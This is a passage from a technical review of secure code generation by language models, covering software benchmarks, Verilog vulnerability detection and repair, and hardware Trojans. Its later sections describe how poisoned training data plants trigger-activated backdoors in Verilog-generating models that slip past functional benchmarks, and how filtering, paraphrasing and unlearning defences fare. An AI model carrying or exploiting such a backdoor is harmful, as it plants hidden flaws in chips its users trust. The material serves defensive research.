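CodeGuard+ still depends on static analysers to assess security. *CWEval* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tests security by running the code. Its 119 tasks cover 31 CWE entries in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python. A security test might impose a time limit, to catch a program that an attacker could stall, or use a tool that reports when a C program reads outside its own memory. For each task, Peng and colleagues wrote a secure and an insecure program that both pass the functional tests, and checked that only the secure one passed the security tests.

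A static rule is an unreliable way to test whether code is secure. One CodeQL rule that searches for unsafe checks on web addresses caught two insecure programs, but it missed two others that had the same flaw in slightly different code and flagged a secure one.

On CWEval, the SafeCoder version of CodeLlama-7B did worse than the original model. The share of programs that worked fell from 30.8% to 15.4%, and the share that both worked and were secure fell from 13.8% to 7.4%. Among the programs that worked, the secure share hardly changed, at 45% before and 48% after. Peng and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to avoid security-sensitive code altogether. HumanEval would not detect this, because its puzzles rarely involve files, passwords or untrusted input. Some of the loss may instead come from general instruction tuning, which SafeCoder's version had also gone through and the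 original had not.

CWEval is still difficult for current models without special security training. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* tested 32 models from seven families on it. Among the families' newest flagships, the share of programs that worked but were insecure ranged from 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### What happened to the missing flaws

*A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2025) examines why joint scores are so much lower. The study applied SVEN, SafeCoder and two methods without fine-tuning to two sets of more than 1,000 Python tasks each. CodeQL rated nearly all the code secure, including the original models' code, so it could hardly have detected an improvement. Two other analysers, Bearer and Bandit, gave much lower scores and sometimes disagreed about whether a method had helped.

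Dai and colleagues then checked a sample of SVEN's programs by hand and found 21 with flaws. CodeQL caught 2 of them, Bandit 3 and Bearer 9. A language model, Qwen2.5-72B, caught 20, but it also flagged 18 of the other 21 programs, which had no flaws. CodeQL's misses weaken SafeCoder's original result in particular, because it relied on CodeQL for both data and scores.

The team also compared each program with what the original model had written for the same task. With DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite on one of the two sets, SVEN turned 47% of the working but insecure programs into ones that had no detected flaw but no longer worked, compared with 14% for SafeCoder. In most of these cases (75% for SVEN and 60% for SafeCoder), the code that had contained the vulnerability was missing. The training also broke programs that were already secure and working, 59% of them with SVEN and 28% with SafeCoder.

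### Rewording the request

Users won't phrase their requests like those in the training data. In *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) tested SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec with reworded prompts. PromSec repeatedly rewrites the prompt until a static analyser finds no flaws in the generated code, without training the code model.

GPT-4o rewrote the comments in each prompt without changing the task. In one version, it turned the comments into a student's informal questions. In another, it reversed the security advice, changing "validate inputs" to "disable input validation".

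On SVEN's original test, 93.7% of a CodeGen model's code was secure, and that share fell by 9 points with the student's questions and by 13 points with the inverted advice. SafeCoder's share fell from 89.0% to 86.3% with the questions and to 80.6% with the inverted advice. These losses are modest. The student's questions are the fairer test of robustness, because the inverted advice is close to an instruction to write insecure code, and a model that follows instructions should respond with somewhat less secure code.

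The results were far worse on a Python benchmark whose unit tests check security and function together:

| Measure | SVEN | SafeCoder | PromSec |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL finds no flaw, original prompt | 66.3% | 64.8% | 98.5% |
| Passes unit tests, original prompt | 5.8% | 3.0% | 13.3% |
| Passes unit tests, student's questions | 2.1% | 1.3% | 4.8% |
| Passes unit tests, inverted advice | 1.3% | 2.8% | 3.1% |

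Part of the fall came from empty answers. SafeCoder wrote a program in 73% of its attempts with the original prompts but in only 46% with the student's questions. The share of those programs that CodeQL accepted fell much less, from 88% to 82%.

The exact rates deserve little weight. Tessa and colleagues also report a score of 7.0% for SVEN on a stricter measure, which requires every analyser and the unit tests to agree. That is higher than the 5.8% that pass the unit tests alone, which is impossible if the measure works as they describe. The comparison also leaves out the original models, which were small, dated from 2022 and 2023, and may have failed most of these tasks without any security training. The audit is good evidence that CodeQL scores are much too high, but weak evidence that the training did harm.

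### Weaknesses left out of training

In their original evaluations, SVEN and SafeCoder had mixed results on weaknesses missing from their training data. On CodeGuard+, SVEN's code was both secure and working in 51% of attempts for the nine weaknesses it was trained on, but in only 28% for the others. Fu and colleagues conclude that SVEN does not generalise. But they don't report the original model's score on each group, and SVEN's code also worked less often on the unseen weaknesses (52% against 61%), so those tasks may be harder.

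The label "unseen" can also be wrong, because a weakness missing from one method's training data may be present in another's. Wang and colleagues compared their method, SecVecCoder, with earlier ones on weaknesses missing from SecVecCoder's training data. SafeCoder beat it by 19 to 30 points on the two StarCoder2 models, but they suspect that SafeCoder's larger training set included those weaknesses. The tests of generalisation are also small. *DeepGuard* (2026), another method trained on SVEN's pairs, uses 12 tasks covering four other weaknesses, as SecVecCoder does.

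Training a model simply to imitate example code may even make its output less secure. *Learn from Your Mistakes* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on C and C++ code covering 110 CWE entries and tested it on 40. The number of vulnerabilities rose from 30 to 58. The paper's own self-play method lowered it to 26. The paper presents this as a test of unseen weaknesses, but some of the 40 entries may have been among the 110 in the training data.

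*Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026) tested model editing, which changes selected weights directly, on 17 unseen CWE entries. Large gains on familiar weaknesses often shrank on unfamiliar ones, though some improvement over the original models remained.

The most encouraging result comes from a different type of training, applied to reasoning models. In *SecPI*, Wang, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave a teacher model, DeepSeek-R1, 1,327 ordinary programming tasks and told it to list the CWE weaknesses that might apply, draft the code, then check and revise it. They then fine-tuned other models on the teacher's reasoning and code, but left the security instructions out of the training prompts. On CWEval, the share of QwQ-32B's programs that were both working and secure rose from 48.2% to 62.2%.

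QwQ-32B, trained only on injection flaws, where an attacker's text ends up running as a command or query, also improved on memory-safety flaws, such as reading past the end of an array. A model trained on memory safety improved even more on injection. The size of these gains is uncertain. The paper's summary gives the memory-safety gain as 9.9 points, but the detailed results give 8.9. Two rows of those results also seem to have swapped labels, because they show more programs that are both correct and secure than the other figures allow.

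SecPI probably transfers better because it trains the model to reason about which weaknesses apply, which lets it use what it learned about memory safety before fine-tuning. SVEN and SafeCoder focus on the tokens of particular repairs, which help little with a flaw that needs a different repair. Retrieval may have a similar effect to SecPI's training. Shi and Zhang found that RESCUE improved results by an average of 3.9 points on weaknesses missing from its reference material, and they suggest that the retrieved text prompts the model to use related knowledge.

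### Other programming languages

Wang, Mündler and colleagues also trained four models on Python alone and tested them on CWEval's tasks in other languages. The share of programs that worked and were secure rose by 4.5 to 14 percentage points. PurpCode, trained with a Python analyser, scored 30.9% in the SecPI team's test, compared with 52% in its own team's test, which was apparently much smaller. The tasks in other languages may explain much of the difference.

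A good score in one language can also come mostly from the library rather than the model. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* reports that working code failed to verify a cryptographic signature properly 73% of the time in Go and 71% in C, but 4% in Python. The Python library refuses to decode a signed token unless the programmer names an algorithm, so nearly every model named one. In the other languages this was optional, and the same models usually didn't do it.

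### Does training on attacks stop other attacks?

The methods so far train models on flawed code. The older form of adversarial training uses inputs altered to fool the model, and researchers have tested it mostly on models that analyse code.

*Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* (2026) introduces Strike, an attack that changes a program's structure and the names in it. The researchers fine-tuned models on the altered programs from one attack at a time, then tested each model against all the attacks. For detecting vulnerabilities, training on Strike's programs gave the best protection against all the attacks. For recognising duplicate code, training on another attack's programs sometimes gave the best protection against that attack. The gains were smallest for summarising code, where the model writes text instead of choosing a label. The fine-tuning did not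 noticeably hurt performance on unaltered programs.

Other results are less favourable. *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors* (2026) reports that training a detector on altered inputs protected it against some kinds of alteration but made it more susceptible to another and less accurate on normal code. In *Vulnerable Code Search* (2026), a retrained search model resisted two attacks on new data, but the attacks had been prepared with other models, so an attacker who studies the retrained model might still succeed.

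Adversarial training can therefore protect a code model against some attacks it hasn't seen, but it may also make the model vulnerable in new ways. It is unclear how well this protection carries over to models that write code, and the one writing task in these experiments improved least.

### What to expect for Verilog

All of this evidence comes from software, so any prediction for Verilog is inference. A model fine-tuned on vulnerable and repaired designs would most likely show a large gain if a tool only searched the code for known patterns, and a much smaller one if each design had to pass functional and security testbenches.

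Verilog makes it easier to copy the look of a repair without its effect. In software, a repair is often a single safer call or an extra check, and its position in the program largely decides when it runs. In hardware, the right line in the right block can still act on the wrong clock cycle. Suppose a model has learned that secure modules set `key_reg` to zero, but not when. It might write this:

```verilog
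// Clears the key one cycle after it arrives
always @(posedge clk or negedge rst_n) begin
  if (!rst_n)
    key_reg <= 128'd0;
  else if (load)
    key_reg <= key_in;
  else
    key_reg <= 128'd0;
end
```

The module clears the key before the calculation has finished using it, so it encrypts the data incorrectly. It would still pass a pattern search, which would find the clearing line, and a security test that reads the register after `done`. Only a functional test would catch this error, which is the hardware version of SVEN's `SELECT ?`.

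A testbench can also miss a real flaw. A module might clear the key correctly after a normal request but not after an abort that arrives in the same cycle as an internal error. The testbench catches this only if it creates that exact sequence. Software tests face a similar problem with programs that keep state, but most CWEval tasks ask for a single function, so its results provide little evidence about flaws that appear only after a particular series of inputs.

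How well training on one weakness carries over to another probably depends on how much the two have in common. A model that has learned to clear keys may well clear a password buffer too, and may do so in VHDL as well as Verilog, because registers and clock edges work the same way in both. There is much less reason to expect it to enforce a write-once lock against direct memory access, since that protection shares almost no code with clearing a register. Hardware code also has no equivalent of the Python library that forces a safe choice, because a plain Verilog register accepts whatever the designer connects to it.

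SecPI's approach might do better, by training a model to check what could go wrong in each state and on each exit path. It would probably work best with large models, since a small one may check for the right problem and still fail to recognize it.

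## What has fine-tuning on hardware vulnerabilities achieved so far?

Researchers have fine-tuned models on flawed hardware designs, but mostly to find or repair flaws in existing code. Writing a new design without such flaws is a different task, so good results at finding and repairing them are only indirect evidence about it.

### Finding, repairing and writing

Let $x$ be the functional description of the encryption module, $v$ its leaky code, $s$ its secure code, and $q$ a question about whether the key stays readable. The three tasks then train three different probabilities:

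| Task | What the model receives | Wanted answer | What training raises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | The leaky code and a question | "Yes" | $p(\text{yes} \mid v, q)$ |
| Repairing | The leaky code and a request to fix it | The secure code | $p(s \mid v)$ |
| Writing | The functional description | The secure code | $p(s \mid x)$ |

The same weights produce all three, so training on one task may help with another, but nothing in the loss requires it to.

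To find the leak, a model only has to detect that nothing clears `key_reg` after the calculation. To repair it, the model must also work out how to clear the register and on which clock cycle, but the request includes a warning that something is wrong, and the model can copy the rest of the module. When it writes the module from a description, it has neither the warning nor the working code.

Yang and colleagues found with SecRTL-Gen that even models without special training often apply what they know about security only when a prompt asks for it. A model that learns to recognise more flaws may therefore still write them into its designs.

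### BugWhisperer: training a model to find flaws

In *BugWhisperer*, Tarek, Saha and colleagues (2025) trained small open models to find security flaws in Verilog. They started from a public collection of 13 flaws that researchers had added to CVA6, an open-source processor core. Four are hardware Trojans. One is in the instruction decoder, two are in an encryption module (one leaks information, the other stops the module from working), and one gives unauthorised access to the processor's control registers. The other nine include a hard-coded key, overlapping memory ranges, wrong privilege levels and a debug port that stays unlocked during reset. None of the 13 is the flaw from the key-register example, where a secret is left over.

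For each flawed module, the team prepared a specification describing its function, registers, ports and flaw. GPT-4 and GPT-4o used the specification to rewrite the module in different styles, for example by renaming signals or splitting a state machine into two blocks. This produced 4,000 vulnerable designs, or about 300 per flaw if they were evenly spread.

Each training example shows the model a secure or vulnerable design and asks about one particular flaw. The wanted reply states whether the flaw is present and explains why. GPT-4o wrote the explanations. Tarek and colleagues trained the models with LoRA at rank 128, with the frozen weights stored at four bits, and kept some designs back for testing. They report these accuracies:

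| Model | Fine-tuned for this task | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 91.3% |
| o1 | No | 86.9% |
| Mistral-7B | Yes | 84.8% |
| o3-mini | No | 83.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | 74.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Yes | 68.7% |
| Mistral-7B | No | 42.5% |

Fine-tuning doubled Mistral's accuracy and brought it level with o3-mini, but GPT-4o did better without special training. Tarek and colleagues consider the tuned model's main advantages to be its lower cost and openness. *BugWhisperer* is still the clearest sign that a small model can learn something about hardware flaws from a few thousand examples, though it is harder to tell how much the model learned.

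### What does 84.8% accuracy mean?

Tarek and colleagues split the data by design, so that no test design appeared in training. But a "design" here probably means one rewritten variant of an original. Each flaw had only one original, so holding out an original would have removed its flaw from training, and the team describes training and testing on the same 13 flaws. If each variant counted as a design, the training data would contain hundreds of variants of every test design, with the same function and the same flaw but different names.

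A model could do well on such a test without understanding the flaws. If every encryption module in its training data contained a Trojan, it could learn to answer yes whenever it was asked about Trojans in an encryption module. Secure versions of the same modules, rewritten in the same styles, would block this shortcut. Tarek and colleagues don't say how many secure designs they used or where they came from. If these were the original code from CVA6, the model might only have needed to tell GPT-4o's style from a human engineer's. A stricter test would include the vulnerable and secure versions of each design and give credit only if the model classified both correctly.

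Training also cut each example at 512 tokens, which had to hold the question, the design, the answer and the explanation. That leaves room for perhaps 40 lines of Verilog, far less than a real instruction decoder needs. Either the variants were short, simplified modules, or training cut off part of them. If it cut from the end, as is common, a long design would have lost its answer too. *Calibration Without Comprehension* (2026) found a similar limit in software. It tested GraphCodeBERT, an older code model, only on samples of up to 512 tokens. The model's F1 score, which reflects both missed flaws and false alarms, was about 62%. The study concludes that detecting realistic flaws requires more context than such models can take in.

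The starting score of 42.5% is odd as well, because tossing a coin would give 50% on any set of yes/no questions. One explanation is that some of Mistral's replies contained no usable answer. If 15% of them were unusable and the rest were guesses, accuracy would be 0.85 × 50% = 42.5%. Part of the gain from training would then come from learning the format of the answer. Another is that the untuned model nearly always gave the same answer. If $\pi$ is the share of questions whose right answer is yes, $t$ the share of those that the model gets right, and $n$ the share it gets right among the others, then

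$$\text{accuracy} = \pi t + (1-\pi)\,n$$

A model that always answers no has $t = 0$ and $n = 1$, so it would score 42.5% if the right answer were yes 57.5% of the time. A third possibility is that the model had to pick the right flaw out of 13. Random guessing would then score about 8%, and 42.5% would be a respectable start. Tarek and colleagues do not explain the figure or report $\pi$, $t$ or $n$ for any model, so readers cannot tell whether the tuned Mistral misses many flaws or raises many false alarms.

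They don't give results by type of flaw either. Nor does *SV-LLM* (2025), a set of agents for checking chip security that includes a tuned Mistral-7B and repeats the same scores. This matters most for the Trojans. If the 13 flaws were equally common in the test, a model that was always right about the nine others and guessed on the four Trojans would score

$$\frac{9}{13} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{4}{13} = 84.6\%$$

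which is almost exactly what the tuned Mistral achieved. There is no evidence that it did this, but the published score can't rule it out.

### Asking for more than a yes

A vulnerability detector is easier to trust if it gives evidence that an engineer can check. *SecureRAG-RTL* (2026), which uses retrieval instead of fine-tuning, gives a language model a summary of the design and details of likely CWE entries, then has it check the design for one entry at a time. If the model reports a flaw, it must also extract the code that contains it.

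*SV-LLM* uses simulation as well. Its agents write a testbench that should trigger the suspected flaw, run it and compare the signals with the expected ones. With GPT-4o, 87% of testbenches triggered and confirmed the intended flaw, compared with 18% when the model wrote them from a single plain request. With o3-mini, the figures were 89% and 43%. Neither model was fine-tuned for the task, so these gains came from splitting the work into steps and revising it.

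Whether a confirmed flaw is harmful may depend on the rest of the chip. In one *SV-LLM* example, a testbench confirms that an authentication module moves to a waiting state whether or not the submitted hash is correct. But the module's only output, a flag for successful authentication, correctly stays at zero. The state change is harmful only if another part of the chip relies on the module's internal state.

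### Repairs from version control

Training a model to repair hardware requires pairs of faulty and corrected code. Fu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *LLM4SecHW*, took theirs from the histories of open-source projects, including OpenTitan and CVA6. They collected more than 11,000 hardware files as they stood before and after a change, along with the developers' comments. They then removed duplicates and files that were too short or too long, leaving just over 3,000 pairs. These pairs contain about 6 million tokens, so the average file has around 1,000, even with the longest files removed. That is twice BugWhisperer's limit for a design, question and answer combined.

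Fu and colleagues added processed versions of the code and fuller descriptions of the changes, which brought their dataset to 15,000 samples. They used these samples to fine-tune StableLM, Falcon and Llama 2 models with about 7 billion parameters each. The models had to name a faulty line or write a corrected file.

Fu and colleagues scored the answers with ROUGE, which measures how many words or runs of words an answer shares with the developer's own correction. They did not simulate the repaired designs or test their security. For single words, if $P$ is the share of the answer's words that also occur in the correction, and $R$ the share of the correction's words that occur in the answer, the score is

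$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

This score is a poor measure of repair. Suppose a model returns the leaky key register unchanged. If we count each stretch of text between spaces as a word, the leaky block has 19 words, all of which occur in the 29-word secure block. $P$ is therefore 1, $R$ is 19/29, and the score is 0.79, although the model has fixed nothing. Llama 2, which Fu and colleagues rate best at repair, scored between 0.50 and 0.81 on the five corrections they list, and beat 0.79 only once. One reason for the lower scores is that the models often stopped before writing the whole file.

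The fine-tuned models' results for locating bugs were erratic. On one correction, Falcon scored 1.0 and Llama 2 0.18, while on another, Llama 2 scored 1.0 and Falcon 0.49. Untuned models scored 0.02 at most, but in the published examples they mainly declined to answer or recommended asking an engineer. As with BugWhisperer, some of the improvement may be because the tuned models attempt the task.

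It is unclear how much of *LLM4SecHW* concerns security, because Fu and colleagues chose changes by label and file type without separating security fixes from ordinary ones. Their two worked examples come from OpenTitan's verification code, which runs in simulation and never becomes part of the chip. One correction replaces a starting value of `0` with `null`, as the language standard requires. The other adds the keyword `automatic` to two tasks in a test class. Fu and colleagues call the original code a significant security vulnerability, saying that separate calls would share variables. But SystemVerilog already gives each call to a class method its own variables, so this change is probably stylistic.

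Both examples also closely resembled cases in the training data. The `null` correction applied to three designs, two of which the models had seen in training. The `automatic` correction changed several files, including three from the training set. The models had learned to repeat a correction in a new file, which is useful but doesn't show that they could fix an unfamiliar flaw.

### Repairs for bugs added on purpose

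Peng, Cui and Jin (2026) created the bugs for *VeriRepair* by altering about 6,500 working Verilog designs. They parsed each design into a syntax tree, which shows how its parts depend on one another, and used the tree to find places where a change was likely to matter, such as conditions, state transitions and register updates. A language model then added a bug there, following one of more than 40 patterns. Peng and colleagues kept a faulty design only if it compiled and behaved differently from the original in simulation.

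This produced about 13,000 pairs of faulty and corrected code. For each pair, a language model also wrote an explanation that locates the error, describes its effect, compares the code with the intended design and derives the repair. Peng and colleagues trained DeepSeek-Coder-7B on both outputs with the loss

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{code}} + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{reasoning}}$$

where $\alpha = 0.5$ gives the repaired code and the explanation equal weight. At test time, the model could also receive similar bugs and their repairs from a database.

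They judged the results far more strictly than Fu and colleagues had. A repair was correct if it matched the known one exactly or if a formal check showed that the two were equivalent. On 1,000 test cases, the share of bugs with at least one correct repair was:

| Version of the model | One attempt | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.7% | 36.9% |
| Trained on repaired code | 49.2% | 69.2% |
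| Trained on repaired code and explanations | 65.3% | 78.7% |
| The same, with similar repairs in the prompt | 76.6% | 87.2% |

Training on repaired code alone raised the first-attempt rate by about 40 points, and adding explanations raised it another 16. That agrees with SecPI's results for software, where models also learned from written reasoning. These gains are good evidence that fine-tuning can teach a 7-billion-parameter model to repair Verilog. But most of the test bugs came from the same kind of process as the training data, so the scores may be lower for mistakes that engineers make. The test set also included some cases from three earlier repair projects, but Peng and colleagues don't report those results separately.

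None of this measures security. The categories are errors in combinational logic, timing, state machines, communication protocols, memory and syntax. Some probably overlap with security, since a faulty state machine can be a security weakness, and BugWhisperer's 13 flaws include one. But the filter that makes the data useful for ordinary repair would probably exclude the key register example, because the flawed and secure versions produce the same encrypted output. A filter for security training would have to do almost the opposite and keep a flaw if the design passes its functional tests but fails a security test.

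### Writing: what happens when models train for function

The closest evidence about writing designs comes from HardSecBench, in which Chen and colleagues compared two families of Verilog models, CodeV-R1 and RTLCoder, with the general models they were built from. *RTLGuard* (2026), a paper on poisoned hardware models, describes RTLCoder as distilled, meaning that it learned from another model's output, and lists CodeV-R1 among systems that use reinforcement learning or agents. The developers of both aimed for working designs, not secure ones, as in other Verilog training such as *VERIRL* (2025).

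The comparison used the Verilog tasks in the single-attempt setting, with the same three prompts as for the other models. When the prompt gave only functional requirements, both families wrote somewhat more secure designs than their base models. CodeV-R1 improved clearly, and its functional and security rates rose further as the hints became more explicit. RTLCoder's functional rate rose, but its security barely improved. It did best with a general security reminder, and both rates fell when the prompt named specific classes of vulnerability.

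Functional training can therefore improve security to some extent without any security examples. One reason may be that a design that barely works also fails many security tests, as in HardSecBench's repair loop. The effect can be small, though. RTLCoder learned to write more working designs but left out nearly the same protections.

CodeV-R1's larger gain may not come from reinforcement learning, because the two families also differ in their base models and training data. Chen and colleagues suggest that RTLCoder did worse with the most explicit hints because a weaker model struggles with a more complex specification. Another possible cause is that training on plain descriptions made RTLCoder worse at using any other kind of prompt. If its base model handles the same hints well, the training is the more likely cause. A developer might solve the first problem with a larger model, but the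 second calls for training data with more varied prompts.

Chen and colleagues conclude that better security will need stronger base models, better data and training that makes secure behaviour the default instead of a response to hints. They did not test such training.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have fine-tuned a Verilog generator on vulnerability pairs and then measured the security of the designs it writes. Yang and colleagues list fine-tuning on adversarial examples only as a proposal in their review of Verilog generation. The existing methods they describe for preventing accidental flaws add outside knowledge instead. For one of these, SecV, Fan and colleagues fine-tuned a small model to check its knowledge graph but did not fine-tune the Verilog generators. Another, SecFSM, looks up remedies for weaknesses in state machines, such as states that the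 circuit can never leave.

A lack of common tests may be part of the reason. Chen and colleagues note that earlier studies of secure Verilog generation mostly used their own test sets. HardSecBench and SecRTL-Gen both date from 2026.

A model trained to find flaws could help in the meantime, by rejecting insecure designs before anyone uses them or trains on them. At BugWhisperer's level of accuracy, it would still accept many insecure designs. Suppose it correctly classifies 85% of secure designs and 85% of insecure ones. With the plain prompt in SecRTL-Gen, about 23% of designs passed the security tests. Out of 1,000 such designs, the model would accept about 196 of the 230 secure ones and 116 of the 770 insecure ones. The insecure share would fall from 77% to 37%, but a generator trained on the accepted designs would still learn from many flaws.

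## Does such training protect against deliberately planted weaknesses?

A planted flaw, unlike an accidental one such as a forgotten key register, is usually meant to escape ordinary tests. It can reach a design in at least four ways. It may already be in code that the model reviews, an attacker may have poisoned the model's training data, a user may ask for it, or the model may add it under certain conditions. Training on vulnerability examples would have to teach the model something different in each case.

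### Finding a Trojan in an existing design

To find a Trojan, a model has to identify logic that almost never activates but would do harm if it did. *TrojanLoC* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained classifiers to do this. The team started with about 4,000 working Verilog designs and had GPT-4.1 write four infected versions of each: one that changes what the design does, one that leaks information, one that stops the design from working, and one that makes it perform worse. This produced more than 17,000 infected designs, with every malicious line labeled. A script then removed comments and variable names that would have given the Trojans away.

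The language models in this system did not train on the Trojans. Xiao and colleagues took models already fine-tuned on ordinary hardware code and used them only to turn code into numbers. Such a model represents each token $k$ of a module as a long list of numbers, $e_k$. The system averages these lists over the module's $t$ tokens:

$$z = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{t} e_k$$

A small network compresses $z$ to 128 numbers, and a classifier built from decision trees learns which values are associated with a Trojan. The results show that a model trained on ordinary Verilog already represents infected and clean modules differently, but not whether training on Trojans would change what a model writes.

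The best classifiers reached an F1 score of 0.99 for infected modules. But about 80% of the modules in the data were infected, so a program that called every module infected would miss nothing, be right in 80% of its alarms, and still score 0.89:

| Method | F1, infected modules | F1, clean modules |
|---|---|---|
| Calling every module infected | 0.89 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompt only | 0.91 | 0.75 |
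| GPT-4o, prompt only | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| TrojanLoC, best version | 0.99 | 0.96 |

GPT-4o came close with no special training. The larger difference is on clean modules, which matters more in practice because most real modules are clean. TrojanLoC's scores imply that it wrongly flags about 4% of them. In a library where one module in 1,000 is infected, an engineer would have to check about 40 false alarms to find one Trojan. TrojanLoC makes checking easier by ranking lines of code by how suspicious they are, and Xiao and colleagues report that the malicious lines consistently appear in the top 3–5%.

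They did not report a test on unfamiliar types of Trojan. They used 80% of the data for training and 20% for testing, so both parts contained the same four types, all written by GPT-4.1. They also didn't say whether they kept all versions of a design in the same part. If they didn't, the classifier may have trained on the clean original of a module it was later tested on. As with BugWhisperer, whose four Trojans appeared in both training and testing, the score is little evidence that the classifier would detect a Trojan that works in a new way.

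There is some reason to expect the training to generalise somewhat. *Demystifying Gate-Level Localization of RTL Trojans* (2026) concludes that Trojans written at the register-transfer level leave stable patterns in a circuit's structure and signal flow after a tool translates the design into gates. TrojanLoC's classifiers confused the four Trojan types fairly often, naming the right one at most 84% of the time, which may mean that they rely on features that Trojans share.

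An attacker can adapt to a detector, though. The review *LLMs for Secure Hardware Design and Related Problems* (Knechtel, Sinanoglu and Karri, 2026) describes TrojanGYM, an automated attacker that kept revising its Trojans until a graph-based detector missed 83% of them. TrojanLoC was not the detector tested, and its published evaluation includes no such attacker. Knechtel, Sinanoglu and Karri also worked on TrojanLoC.

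### How poisoned data creates a backdoor

An attacker can also corrupt the model that will write the designs instead of tampering with the designs directly. The attacker publishes code examples that pair a prompt trigger with malicious Verilog, and a developer later trains the model on them. A prompt trigger is something in the request, such as a particular word. It differs from a Trojan's trigger, which is a rare condition inside the finished circuit.

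Mankali, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *RTL-Breaker*, showed that poisoned training data can plant a backdoor in a model that writes Verilog. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on data in which 4–5% of the examples were poisoned. The model then wrote malicious designs when the prompt contained a trigger and normal ones otherwise. In two of the five case studies, they also tested the backdoored model on VerilogEval, where it scored only 3% and 5% lower than a clean model. A developer who relied on that benchmark would not have noticed the backdoor. In another case, the altered circuit gave correct results but was slower than it should have been, so no functional test could have caught it.

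Ordinary vulnerability pairs would do little against such a backdoor. Suppose a developer adds pairs of infected and clean designs to the training data and uses SafeCoder's penalty, $-\ln(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of a malicious token. The backdoored model almost never writes that token in response to an ordinary request. If $p$ is 0.001, the penalty is also about 0.001, and training changes almost nothing. With the prompt trigger, $p$ might be 0.9 and the penalty 2.30, which is large enough for training to have an effect. But the developer could only include the trigger in the training requests if they already knew it.

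### Filtering the data

*SafeTune* (Rezakhani, Mashnoor and colleagues, 2026) is designed to remove the poison before training. A filter turns each design into a graph of how data flows through it. A neural network estimates from the graph how likely the design is to contain a Trojan, and the filter drops the design if the estimate is too high. A second step rewrites each description in several ways, scores the versions for suspicious wording and keeps the one with the lowest score. SafeTune can also paraphrase users' requests after deployment to try to remove any triggers they contain.

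Rezakhani and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and CodeLlama-13B on 1,000 examples that included Trojans, then sent each model 125 requests with prompt triggers. Without any defence, 94% and 96% of the attacks succeeded, respectively. Filtering the training data lowered these rates only to 91% and 94%. Paraphrasing the requests without filtering the data lowered them to 37% and 40%, and doing both lowered them to 33% and 37%. Nearly all of the protection came from paraphrasing. The models' VerilogEval scores hardly changed.

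Rezakhani and colleagues also tested the filter under favourable conditions, because they drew its training data and the poisoned examples from the same set of 2,500, which ChatGPT-5.1 had expanded from 70 known Trojans. They don't report how many poisoned examples got through, but a few may be enough for an attack to succeed. In *Semantic Consensus Decoding*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned only 1% of a 7-billion-parameter model's training data, and 46% of attacks still succeeded on average. If 5% of a data set were poisoned, a filter that caught four-fifths of the poisoned examples would leave about 1% of the data poisoned.

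Paraphrasing also has limits. With both measures in place, 72% of attacks on Qwen still worked when the request was for a small microcontroller. Rezakhani and colleagues suggest that some backdoors respond to the meaning of a request, which a good paraphrase preserves. Yang and colleagues found the same when they used GPT-5 to paraphrase requests. On VerilogEval, about half of the attacks still succeeded when the prompt trigger was a natural part of the request, compared with 5–20% for other triggers.

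Filtering would also interfere with training on vulnerabilities, because a filter that removes every design with a Trojan would remove the insecure version in each Trojan pair. A developer would need to filter only the code that the model should imitate, and store the insecure versions separately so that nobody mistakes them for good examples.

### Unlearning the poison

If the model has already learned from poisoned data, a developer can try to make it forget. Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *SALAD*, tested six such methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. The model had trained on 835 poisoned designs from RTL-Breaker, mixed with a standard set of ordinary Verilog examples. A common form of unlearning minimises

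$$L = L_{\mathrm{retain}} - \lambda\,L_{\mathrm{forget}}$$

where $L_{\mathrm{retain}}$ is the usual loss on examples to keep, $L_{\mathrm{forget}}$ is the loss on examples to forget, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly to forget. The minus sign makes training reward the model for doing badly on the poisoned designs. The developer must therefore know which designs these are. Unlearning can clean up after a discovery, but it can't find a hidden backdoor.

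Wang and colleagues measured success mainly by how much of the text of the poisoned designs the model still reproduced:

| Model | Overlap with the poisoned designs |
|---|---|
| Trained on the poisoned data | 94.3% |
| Never trained on it | 74.3% |
| After gradient ascent, an aggressive method | 2.8% |
| After SimNPO, a milder method | 72.5% |

The second row is the sensible target. Even a clean model reproduces about three-quarters of the text, because a poisoned design is mostly ordinary Verilog. A model that reproduces only 2.8% has probably forgotten much of that ordinary code too. Wang and colleagues warn that the aggressive methods harm Verilog generation. In another of their experiments, they used gradient ascent to make a model forget leaked benchmark problems, and its first-attempt score on VerilogEval fell from 43% to 0% within three rounds.

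SimNPO's 72.5% doesn't show that the backdoor has gone, although it looks much better. The malicious part of a design may be only a few lines, so a model could still write them with little effect on the overlap. Wang and colleagues did not report how often a prompt trigger still produced malicious code after unlearning. They also contradict themselves about SimNPO, calling it less suitable for malicious code in one place and choosing it as the best method for that purpose in another.

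Vulnerability pairs could make unlearning more precise. If the developer has a clean version of each poisoned design, masks like SafeCoder's can limit the penalty to the malicious lines. The masks work better here than for the leaky key register, because a Trojan adds code to the bad version instead of leaving out necessary code.

### Blocking the backdoor during generation

In *Semantic Consensus Decoding*, Yang and colleagues leave the backdoored model unchanged and intervene while it generates code. They assume that attackers prefer to hide a prompt trigger in words that don't affect what the circuit does, such as a remark about style or quality, because a trigger that changed the circuit's function could cause it to fail a functional test. A small language model therefore reduces the request to its functional requirements. The code model then predicts each token twice, once from the full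 request and once from the reduced one.

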